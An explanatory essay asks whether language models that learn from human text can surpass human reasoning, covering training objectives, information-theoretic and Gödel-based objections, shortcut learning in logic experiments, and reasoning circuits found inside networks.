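# Whether AI systems that learn logic from text can surpass human reasoning, and by what mechanisms

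## What it would mean to surpass human reasoning

A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People now use assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for work that takes reasoning, from writing software to proving theorems. Developers train these models mainly on text that people wrote, such as encyclopedias, research papers, computer code and forum arguments. This raises the question of whether a model can reason better than the people who wrote that text, or the engineers who built the model.

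There is a simple argument that a model trained to predict human text cannot surpass human reasoning. The people who wrote the text were trying to answer a question or win a game, whereas the model is trained only to match what they wrote. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) starts from this worry, noting that one might assume the model can at best equal an expert. Suppose a group of people get a certain kind of sum wrong one time in ten. A model that predicts their text perfectly will give wrong answers a probability of one in ten, and will write one about that often. Better prediction brings the model closer to the people it learns from, including their errors. The argument is incomplete, because predicting many writers may require more knowledge than any one of them had. How far it holds depends on how developers train and use these models, and on what "reasoning" and "surpass"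 mean.

### From predicting text to writing out reasoning

Training starts by cutting text into tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. The network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, of which there may be more than a trillion. From a stretch of text it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares this with the token that did come next and shifts the parameters slightly, so that the actual token would have got a higher probability. The quantity to maximise, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write it in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, is

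$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens that the network uses, and $\Theta$ stands for the parameters. A token to which the network gave a probability of 0.5 adds log 0.5, or about −0.69, to the sum. At a probability of 0.9 it would add only −0.11, so the sum rises as predictions improve. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A false sentence in the training text counts exactly as much as a true one, though developers do tilt the mixture toward sources they trust, such as Wikipedia and books. After trillions of tokens the result is a base model.

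To generate text, a program picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) likens the training task to autocomplete, and a base model does behave that way. Someone who types an instruction may get back more instructions in the same style. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of requests with good responses, so it is still learning to imitate, but from a more select group of writers.

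A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them to get 408. The steps become part of the text from which the model predicts the rest, so it can use 340 and 68 to predict the answer instead of producing 408 in a single step. Bowman compares this with a student showing their work on a math test. Nobody designed this ability into GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Bowman recounts that researchers noticed it only after the model had been in wide use for several months. Developers have since built reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

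In training by reward, unlike in imitation, the model writes several answers of its own, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from people who say which answer they prefer, or from a checker, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects an answer. A checker can be a test suite for a computer program, another model, or a proof assistant, which is software that verifies every step of a proof in a formal language. In the simplest version that van Duijn and colleagues describe, the checker returns only +1 or −1. Because nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer, the argument from imitation applies in full only to models without this kind of training. Zhang and colleagues leave such later training out of their analysis.

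### Logic and reasoning

Logic concerns which conclusions follow from which premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives roughly this example: if university fees are high, only rich students will enroll; fees are high; therefore only rich students will enroll. The argument is valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. The conclusion may still be false, because a premise may be false. The argument is valid because of its form, "if p then q; p; therefore q", so every argument of that form is valid, whatever its subject. The argument that Smoothy the swan is white because all swans observed so far have been white is not valid. Its premises make the conclusion more likely, but Smoothy may be black.

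Validity does not come in degrees. A child's valid inference is as valid as a professor's, so in one sense nobody can surpass anyone else at logic. People differ in how reliably they follow the rules and for how many steps, but ordinary computer programs have been better than people at that for decades, and few would say those programs reason better than people.

Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, held that it is a mistake to identify reasoning with proof, because reasoning is a procedure for revising beliefs and removes them as well as adding them. If a university official believes both premises about fees and then learns that many poor students have enrolled, the official has to give up one of the premises. The rule of inference is still valid, but it doesn't help the official choose which premise to give up. Harman also noted that anyone's beliefs imply endless trivialities, such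 as 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, which it would be irrational to spend time deriving. He still thought that logic might have a special role in helping people determine what not to believe, through the avoidance of inconsistency, and admitted to feeling, "perhaps irrationally", that there must be some special connection between logic and reasoning.

The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that even mathematics requires more than logic, although its axioms are fixed and every step of a finished proof is a deduction. In *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, Poincaré (1905) wrote that pure analysis offers "a thousand different ways on which we can embark in all confidence", and the mathematician still has to pick the one that leads to the goal. He compared a reader who has only logic to a spectator who knows only the rules of chess and can confirm that each move is legal but has no idea why the player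 made it. He called the missing faculty intuition and denied that logic could supply it.

A machine does not need intuition, in whatever sense Poincaré meant, to do the same job. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) counts AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as superhuman, and nearly all the difficulty of Go lies in choosing among legal moves. The distinction still matters for language models, because a model could learn every rule of logic from text and still choose poor premises, pursue dead ends and answer questions that nobody needed answered. To reason better than people, it would have to make better choices as well as fewer mistakes.

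### What counts as surpassing

A result from August 2026 shows that "surpass" can mean many things. Jarred Sumner, who works at the AI company Anthropic and is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that was then unproved. The conjecture is that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that matter for the distribution of the prime numbers lie on a single vertical line. The attempt failed, but according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), it produced a proof of a weaker result, that at least 67.2% of those zeros lie on the line, up from the 41.6% mathematicians had previously reached. Two mathematicians at the company, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied and validated the proof. Another staff member worked with Claude on a version for the proof assistant Lean,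 which accepted it.

Claude clearly did better than Sumner at number theory, but that is a low standard, because the developers of a system are seldom experts in the field being tested. AI research is the exception, since the developers specialize in it, and a system that outdid them could help to build its successor. Sumner could still run Lean on the formal proof to check a result that he could hardly have found himself, provided that someone competent had confirmed that the formal statement was the intended one.

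Claude is harder to compare with Alpöge and Furman. They understood the proof well enough to restate it in a concise note for experts, but nobody knows whether either of them could have found it given a free year. The main ingredients were already in print, in a 2000 paper by Bombieri and a recent series by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, but no specialist had published a better bound by combining them. So Claude went past the best published work on one problem, but that does not make it a better number theorist than the people who published that work.

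Scales of AI ability mostly use percentiles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which a system is "competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on a task, "expert" at the 90th, "exceptional" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms every human. Percentiles suit exams but work badly for open problems, where everyone scores zero until somebody succeeds.

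*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher bar for superintelligence. On virtually all tasks, the system would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper limits the experts' technology because people with better tools solve more problems, and without a cut-off the human side could always win by first building a superintelligence and giving it the task. Nobody has organised number theorists on that scale to improve the 41.6% bound, so Claude's proof is not evidence about this comparison.

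The argument from imitation involves yet another group, the people who produced the training data. Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as a model trained on data from several experts scoring higher on average than the best of them. A chess model could transcend a set of beginners in this sense and still lose to any decent club player.

Claims to surpass people also differ in how broad they are. Claude's proof settled one question while it was failing to solve a bigger, related one. AlphaGo is superhuman across a whole game but not competent at anything else. Morris and colleagues separate only narrow from general ability, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised as too coarse in 2025, proposing five levels of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a problem that finer levels don't solve, which is that performance on a set of tasks is only as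 general as the set, and the party making the claim chooses the set. Anthropic, for example, chose to publish the zeta result. It reports that Claude's first 650 ideas all failed, but not how many other ambitious requests were unsuccessful.

An AI system could surpass human reasoning in different ways. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, summarises the three forms he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects, and a quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. The guide compares them to a baker, who can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

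AI systems can easily surpass people in speed and number. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can take in several books within seconds, and that engineers can copy an AI system along with its memory. AI systems can also surpass people in breadth fairly easily. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that language models have capabilities beyond the scope of any one person, which can be true even of a model that is worse than specialists in every field. Genewein and colleagues say that a system that matched experts across a broad set of tasks, without exceeding them in any, would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

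Much of the zeta result looks like persistence. After the 650 failures, Sumner asked for another attempt, and for a day and a half Claude directed some 60 subagents, further instances of Claude that worked on parts of the problem. Thirty of them tried and failed to develop new ideas, while two developed the key ones. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, roughly the length of two hundred long books, while Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". But the step Anthropic singles out is the decision to treat an entire space of functions at once, which is the kind of choice Poincaré had in mind. Here a model chose, once, a better route than the specialists had published, though this does not show quality in Bostrom's sense, since nothing about the proof suggests that people could not have found it. The outcome alone also does not show whether Claude chose well or just tried a great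 many routes and could recognise the one that worked.

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms by which a model might surpass its sources. It could pool what many people knew when they wrote the training text, and a larger model with more data may extract more from that text. A model could also write out its reasoning in steps, search many candidate answers with the help of a checker, or train on its own solutions that a checker has accepted. In the most ambitious proposal, AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems.

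## Whether deduction can yield more than the text contained

Most of these mechanisms work on existing text and add no new facts about the world. Several arguments, some much older than language models, imply that working this way cannot produce anything new. If any of these arguments were right, it would hardly matter how well the mechanisms worked.

### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace wrote in an 1842 memoir that the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. Alan Turing (1950) quoted the remark as one of the main objections to the idea that machines could think.

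Turing noted that Babbage's Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed, a suitable program could make it mimic any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have too, but this does not show that any can. Some people objected that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from what a teacher planted. Others objected that a machine can never surprise us, and he replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do.

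Surprise is weak evidence, since a faulty machine can also surprise people. Turing had a better reply, that the objection rests on a false assumption. People assume that all the consequences of a fact occur to us "as soon as a fact is presented to a mind", so they see no value in merely working them out.

Lovelace's remark is true if it means that a machine's program and input determine what it does. But the programmer may not know what the program will find. Jarred Sumner could order Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, but he could not have told it how to improve the bound on the zeros. Lovelace's remark describes the developers of a language model even less well, because they write the procedure that adjusts the parameters, not the parameters themselves.

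### The information argument

Information theory offers a more precise version of the objection, the data-processing inequality. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $X$ the text that contains evidence about it, and $Y$ anything that a computer produces from $X$, such as a trained model or its answers. Then

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a blurred photograph of a number plate leaves a 3 and an 8 equally likely. Software can turn the blur into a crisp 8, but it will be wrong half the time, because nothing in the photograph settles the matter.

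Philosophers have long made a similar claim about deduction, that it only makes explicit what the premises already contain. The premises of a valid argument cannot be true while its conclusion is false, so someone who accepts them has already ruled out every situation that the conclusion rules out. On this view, a model that reasoned flawlessly from its training text would only restate it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, accept the inequality but dispute what people infer from it. They also discuss a related result about Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. For any computable transformation $f$,

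$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

where $c$ is a constant. Now imagine a library of every theorem that has a proof of up to a million symbols from some set of axioms. A short program could print the whole library, given enough time, so by this measure the library contains hardly more than the axioms do.

Mutual information is also poorly suited to mathematics. It measures uncertainty about things that could have turned out differently, whereas a theorem is necessarily true. The training text, the model and the best living mathematician therefore all have zero bits of information about any theorem, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. This does not show that machines cannot learn by reasoning, because the same argument would apply to mathematicians, who, as Finzi and colleagues point out, derive new knowledge from axioms without external information.

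### The cost of working things out

Neither measure accounts for the amount of computation required. The only two primes whose product is 8,633 are 89 and 97, so anyone who has the number has, in the information-theoretic sense, all the information about its factors. Multiplying 89 by 97 takes one step on a calculator, but a person looking for the factors by dividing 8,633 by each prime in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) would not reach 89 until the 24th attempt.

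The gap between multiplying primes and factoring their product widens fast as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but recovering them by trial division could mean testing roughly 10²⁹⁷ primes. Much better methods exist, though no published one could factor a product of this size on existing computers. Someone who did find the factors would gain zero bits of information, yet could read messages encrypted with that number.

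The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine the best moves in every position. Everything players have discovered over centuries about openings and the value of pieces was implicit in those rules, but there are far too many possible games for anyone to work through them all. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play better than any human using only the rules and games against itself.

Philosophers who study knowledge with formal logic ran into the same problem, which they call logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* shows how it arises. Write $K\varphi$ for "the agent knows $\varphi$", and suppose that the agent knows $\varphi$ and that $\psi$ follows logically from it. Then $\varphi \to \psi$ is a theorem. The standard rules credit the agent with knowing every theorem, so $K(\varphi \to \psi)$ holds. One of the standard axioms is

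$$K(\varphi \to \psi) \to (K\varphi \to K\psi)$$

and $K\psi$ follows. An agent who knew the axioms of arithmetic would thus know everything that follows from them, including results that took mathematicians centuries to prove.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka noted in 1962 that people do not use the word "know" this way, since a person "may fail to see that p entails q". He later proposed modeling such a person as treating some impossible situations as possible, because the person has not noticed the contradictions in them. Other logicians distinguish implicit knowledge, which includes every consequence of what a person knows, from explicit knowledge, which also requires the person to be aware of the proposition.

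That distinction applies to a large body of text. The ingredients of Claude's zeta bound were in print before anyone combined them, so in a sense the mathematical literature implied the result while no mathematician knew it. No one knows how many other such results the literature implies or how much effort it would take to find them.

### Information for a reasoner with limited computing

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the cost into account. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, they consider every program $P$ that assigns probabilities to possible data and runs within the limit. The best program, $P^*$, is the one that minimises

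$$|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log 1/P(X)]$$

$|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data, given the program's predictions. They call the length of the best program the *epiplexity* of the data, and the remaining bits its *time-bounded entropy*. Roughly, epiplexity is the structure that an observer with this much computing power can learn, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that observer. A string of alternating 0s and 1s has little of either, while a record of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity.

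Computing can increase both quantities. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a random seed of $k$ bits into a longer string of $n$ bits that no feasible test can tell from coin tosses. The ordinary entropy of the output is still $k$ bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to $n$. The added information is useless, since the observer cannot learn anything from it.

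To study useful structure, they experimented with cellular automata. In the simplest of these, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updates it based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. With rule 30, the models made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving with more computing, and the measured epiplexity was high. The rules are almost the same length and take the same time to run, so computing can create something to learn, noise, or almost nothing.

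Finzi and colleagues also question the claim that a model trained on human data cannot surpass human intelligence. They borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the murderer's name in the last chapter has to work it out from the clues. Predicting a text can therefore require an inference that its writer never made.

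They tested this with a program that generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities. The program had the full table and never had to estimate anything, but the model saw only part of it. To predict as well as possible, the model had to use that part and estimate the rest from the sequence so far. The trained models reached the accuracy that this combination allows.

These are small artificial tasks. The theorems also assume that one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and cryptographers rely on them, though nobody has proved that they exist. Even with that assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the size of the data, which they call a very modest amount. They think there is probably no limit to how far the best predictor can exceed the program that generated the data, but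 they have no proof. A model may also learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to its intended task. The reply to the information argument depends only on the fact that working out consequences takes every reasoner time, so it holds without these results.

### The Lucas-Penrose argument

Another objection is that although machines can deduce things nobody knew, people can see truths that no machine can deduce. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made this argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later revived it. They start from Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems, which concern formal systems, meaning sets of axioms with rules of inference that a machine could apply. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent system with a certain amount of arithmetic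 has statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and it cannot prove its own consistency.

For a system $F$, Gödel constructed a sentence about numbers, $G$, that in effect means "$F$ does not prove this sentence". Suppose $F$ did prove $G$. Then a proof of $G$ would exist, and $F$ could prove by arithmetic that it exists, so $F$ would also prove the denial of $G$. Therefore, if $F$ is consistent, it does not prove $G$. That is what $G$ means, so $G$ is true.

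Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, applied this to the mind:

1. A machine is a concrete version of some formal system, and the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
3. People can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the machine is not an adequate model of the mind, and the same goes for any other machine.

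An engineer could add the machine's Gödel sentence to its axioms, but Lucas pointed out that this would make a different machine with its own Gödel sentence.

Even if the argument worked, it would establish very little about who reasons better. Lucas claimed only that the mind is better in this one respect. A machine that could not produce its own Gödel sentence might still outdo every mathematician on the questions mathematicians ask. Some natural theorems are also unprovable in particular systems. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, that certain sequences of numbers always end at zero. But Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 with stronger methods, and a machine can use them too.

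The argument has a gap at step 3. Gödel showed that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and the machine can prove that too. Gödel's second theorem depends on this, as Detlefsen explains in *Gödel's theorems* (1998). To assert $G$ itself, a person has to know that $F$ is consistent, and people often cannot tell. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system Church had devised, which Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser later proved inconsistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is now wide consensus that arguments of this type fail.

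We also don't know that people are consistent. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves its own Gödel sentence, and the argument doesn't apply to it. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", which people drop when they notice them. But they may not notice. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Language models also contradict themselves, so Lucas's consistent machine is a poor description of them too.

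Penrose's 1994 version tries to avoid relying on a judgement about some unfamiliar system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets it out roughly as follows. Suppose a mathematician's reasoning is exactly that of a system $F$. She knows her reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, so $F$ is sound. So is $F'$, which is $F$ plus the assumption that her reasoning is that of $F$. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of $F'$ is true. But $F'$ cannot prove that sentence, although by assumption her reasoning is that of $F'$. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures her reasoning.

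The philosopher David Chalmers thought the weakest step in Penrose's argument was the mathematician's claim to know that she is sound. He argued that this claim leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct mistakes like Kempe's, and that only what they regard as "unassailable" has to be sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this answer too vague to help.

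People face the same kind of limit. C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so. Turing had already observed in 1950 that catching out one machine does not mean beating all machines, and that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one, and so be unable to construct the relevant Gödel sentence.

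Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. He believed the first, but recognised that his theorems are compatible with the second. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) likewise concludes that the theorems alone do not imply that minds are more than machines.

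### What only observation can settle

The data-processing inequality does set a limit when the missing fact could have been otherwise. Finzi and colleagues applied rule 30 four times to random rows of 32 cells and trained a model to predict the result from the starting row with its first $h$ cells hidden. The model's loss, which measures its remaining uncertainty in bits, fell to $h$. The computing needed to reach that level grew exponentially with $h$, as one would expect if the model had to try all $2^h$ ways of filling in the hidden cells and eliminate those that did not fit. More computing did not lower the loss further, because the hidden cells were random and the model had no other record of them.

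Deduction from text can settle a question about the world only if the text implies the answer. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new drug damages the liver in one patient in a thousand. If everything published about chemistry and the human body implies an answer, a good enough reasoner could in principle deduce it, and the researchers might not need a trial. If the published material is compatible with either answer, they have to give the drug to patients and check for liver damage. It can be hard to tell in advance which is the case, so a better reasoner may need fewer experiments than people do, but it will still need some.

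Observation may also be needed to decide which of two conflicting premises to give up. If two published trials contradict each other and no other published evidence favours one of them, only another trial will help. Mathematics depends much less on observation because its axioms are already in print, though the standard axioms of set theory do not settle every question.

None of this limits a machine more than it limits a person who has read the same text and has no other source of information. But people can also get new information by running the trial. Developers can give an AI system new information too, by connecting it to laboratory equipment or letting it request measurements. The inequality still holds for that system, but $X$ now includes results that nobody had written down when training began.

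## How a language model learns logic from text

Nobody programs the rules of inference into a language model, so any logic in a base model comes from learning to predict text in which people were reasoning. The model might learn the rules the writers followed, or it might learn simpler patterns that usually produce the same tokens.

### Reasoning in the training text

A worked solution might contain "7 − 4 = 3, and 3 × 7 = 21". To give 21 a high probability, the network must have memorised the product or be able to compute it. Textbooks and websites contain so many similar calculations with different numbers that a general method takes up less of the network than a list of answers. Each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, so a network that can carry out the step will predict the line better. Code leaves even less room for error, because a program with a wrong step often fails, and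 people mostly publish versions that work. Forum arguments contain plenty of bad reasoning, but other users often point out the mistakes, and the network learns to predict those corrections too.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to find out which documents a model depends on when it reasons. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of the line between two points. The direct way to measure a document's influence on an answer is to delete the document, train the model again and see how the answer's probability changes. Nobody can do that for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with

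$$I(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x,\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer, and $L$ is the model's prediction error on document $x$. Giving the document slightly more weight in training would shift the parameters in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla L$. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly the rest of the training text holds the parameters in place. Multiplying by $\nabla f$ converts the shift into a change in the answer's log-probability.

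The researchers ranked 5 million training documents this way for every question. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, they found the answer there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, although steps of many of the answers appeared elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these questions showed a method instead. For example, code or formulas for computing a slope were in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users correct one another, supplied about ten times as many of the most influential documents as its share of the training text would predict. It was also overrepresented among the documents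 that made the models' answers less likely, and nobody has explained why.

The sample covered only 2.5 billion tokens, so rare documents outside it may have mattered more, though Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such easy arithmetic. A more important limit is that documents useful for one slope question tended to help with other slope questions, but mostly not with other kinds of problem. This is evidence that the models learned methods for particular kinds of problem, but it doesn't show that they learned logic in general.

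Some of what helps a model learn logic may not depend on the text's subject matter. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that models learned better from language, code and mathematics if they were first trained on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) cites a related result, that a model with 1 billion parameters benefited more per token from text in formal languages than from natural language.

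### The rule or a shortcut

A model that answers a logic problem correctly may not have deduced the answer. To study this, researchers use artificial problems that a program can generate and solve. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 model that had learned to fill in missing words, on such problems. Like nearly all language models, RoBERTa is a transformer, a network of stacked layers, each with "attention heads" that copy information from one position in the text to another. Each problem had up to 16 facts and 9 rules in simple English, followed by a statement to judge true or false. Statements that did not follow from the facts and rules counted as false. For instance, one fact might be that Bob is big, and two rules might be that big people are rough and that rough people are green. Deducing that Bob is green then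 takes two steps.

After training on problems of up to three steps, the model correctly answered 99.3% of new problems of that kind and 97.6% of problems that needed five steps. A model trained on problems of up to two steps correctly answered only 37.2% of the five-step problems. When people reworded the problems in more natural English, accuracy fell to about 66%, but it rose to 98.8% when the training included other reworded problems.

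Clark and colleagues also deleted sentences one at a time. Deleting a sentence that every proof of a statement needs should change the answer from true to false. The model changed its answer in only 81% of these cases, whereas a theorem prover would do so every time. The researchers left open whether the model was "reasoning".

A small example shows how a model could be right without the deduction. Suppose that Alice is kind and tall, and that these rules hold:

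1. If Alice is kind, she is calm.
2. If Alice is calm and tall, she is wise.
3. If Alice is wise, she is happy.
4. If Alice is rude, she is sad.

Suppose a logic problem asks whether the statement "Alice is happy" is true. Its rules can be applied in sequence to show that it is. Alice is kind, so she is calm. She is calm and tall, so she is wise, and therefore she is happy. A model could also answer "true" just by counting the rules, if all it had learned was that statements in its training problems were usually true when there were at least four rules.

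If we replace the fact that Alice is kind with the fact that she is rude, rule 4 makes her sad, but nothing makes her calm. It therefore doesn't follow that she is wise or happy, and the correct answer is "false". The model that counts rules still answers "true", because there are still four.

Counting rules works as often as it does because adding a rule can never undo a proof, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable statements. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that a trained model relied on this pattern. They used BERT, a slightly older relative of RoBERTa, and problems like the one about Alice, with 5 to 30 properties and up to six steps. They first set BERT's parameters by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one round of deductions. This version solved every problem, which showed that BERT had the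 capacity for the task.

Then they trained BERT in the usual way on problems from two generators. A "rules first" generator wrote random facts and rules and worked out which statements were true. An "answers first" generator chose which statements would be true and wrote facts and rules to fit. Either could produce any problem in the space, yet a model trained on one kind did badly on the other, as these accuracies show:

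| Training problems | Test problems | No steps | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

A model trained on a mixture of both kinds of problem scored high on that mixture. After a slight change to the answers-first generator, the model's accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%, where random guessing would score 50%.

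In the rules-first problems, about half of the statements were true when there were 38 rules, and 92.7% were true when there were 80. Zhang, Li and colleagues removed this correlation between the rule count and the answer for problems with up to 80 rules and trained BERT again. Its accuracy on six-step answers-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, so the correlation had caused some of its errors. But the number of facts and the average length of the rules also predict the answer, and combinations of such features predict it better. To balance the answers for just one combination of these three features, they would have had to generate at least 55 times as many problems. They concluded that removing all such shortcuts from the training data is not feasible.

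High accuracy on problems from a single source is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the rule. But these experiments do not show that language models cannot learn it. BERT has about 110 million parameters, and it had to answer without writing any steps. True-or-false questions are also unusually easy to guess. Claude could not have produced its proof about the zeta function by counting, because Lean checked every step.

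### Circuits for inference

Researchers can also look for the rule inside the network. They have found circuits, which are groups of parts that carry out a task together. One of the simplest circuits copies earlier text. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the text now reads "Mrs", attention heads called induction heads find the earlier "Mrs" and raise the probability of "Dalloway".

To learn logic, a model has to do more than copy text, because a rule such as "if p then q" has to work for any p. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for something like variables in Meta's Llama3-70B. They gave it patterns of random words, such as "cat lamp cat, river seven river, green fork", where the next word should be "green". The model was right 95% of the time, even though associations between the words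 are no help in this task.

They found that the model did this in three stages. Heads in the early layers marked each word by its role in the pattern, A or B, based on which words matched. Heads in the middle layers predicted that the next role would be A. Heads in the later layers then looked up which word was playing A in the current pattern and produced "green".

To test this account, Yang and colleagues ran the model on pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. Copying the output of these heads from one run into the other changed the model's prediction as expected. As they disabled more of these heads, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero, while disabling other heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost none were left. The variables still carried traces of the particular words, so they were not perfectly abstract. *Assign and Add* (2026)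 notes that variable binding (keeping track of what each symbol stands for) often relies on induction heads. In Llama3-70B, though, the heads that predicted roles were largely different from the ones that copied words.

Networks can also chain two facts without writing out the intermediate step. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The network first represented Texas and then predicted Austin. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of "antonym" with that of "synonym", the network completed "the opposite of small is" with "little" instead of "large".

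Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied how training produces such circuits. They invented 2,000 entities and 20 facts about each, in the style of "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". They trained a small transformer on all the facts and on some of the conclusions that follow from two of them, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". After about 14,000 training steps, the network had memorised this material but got at most 9.2% of the other conclusions right. After roughly 50 times as much training, it got almost all of them right. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement grokking.

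Wang and colleagues explain the delay in terms of storage. A network that memorises has to store every conclusion separately. The later circuit looks up Michelle in the lower layers and her year of birth in the upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of each fact and no list of conclusions. The training procedure penalised large parameters, which slowly pushed the network toward the circuit that stores less. When the training data contained more conclusions per fact, the circuit saved more storage and replaced memorisation sooner. Adding data without changing that ratio did not speed up the switch.

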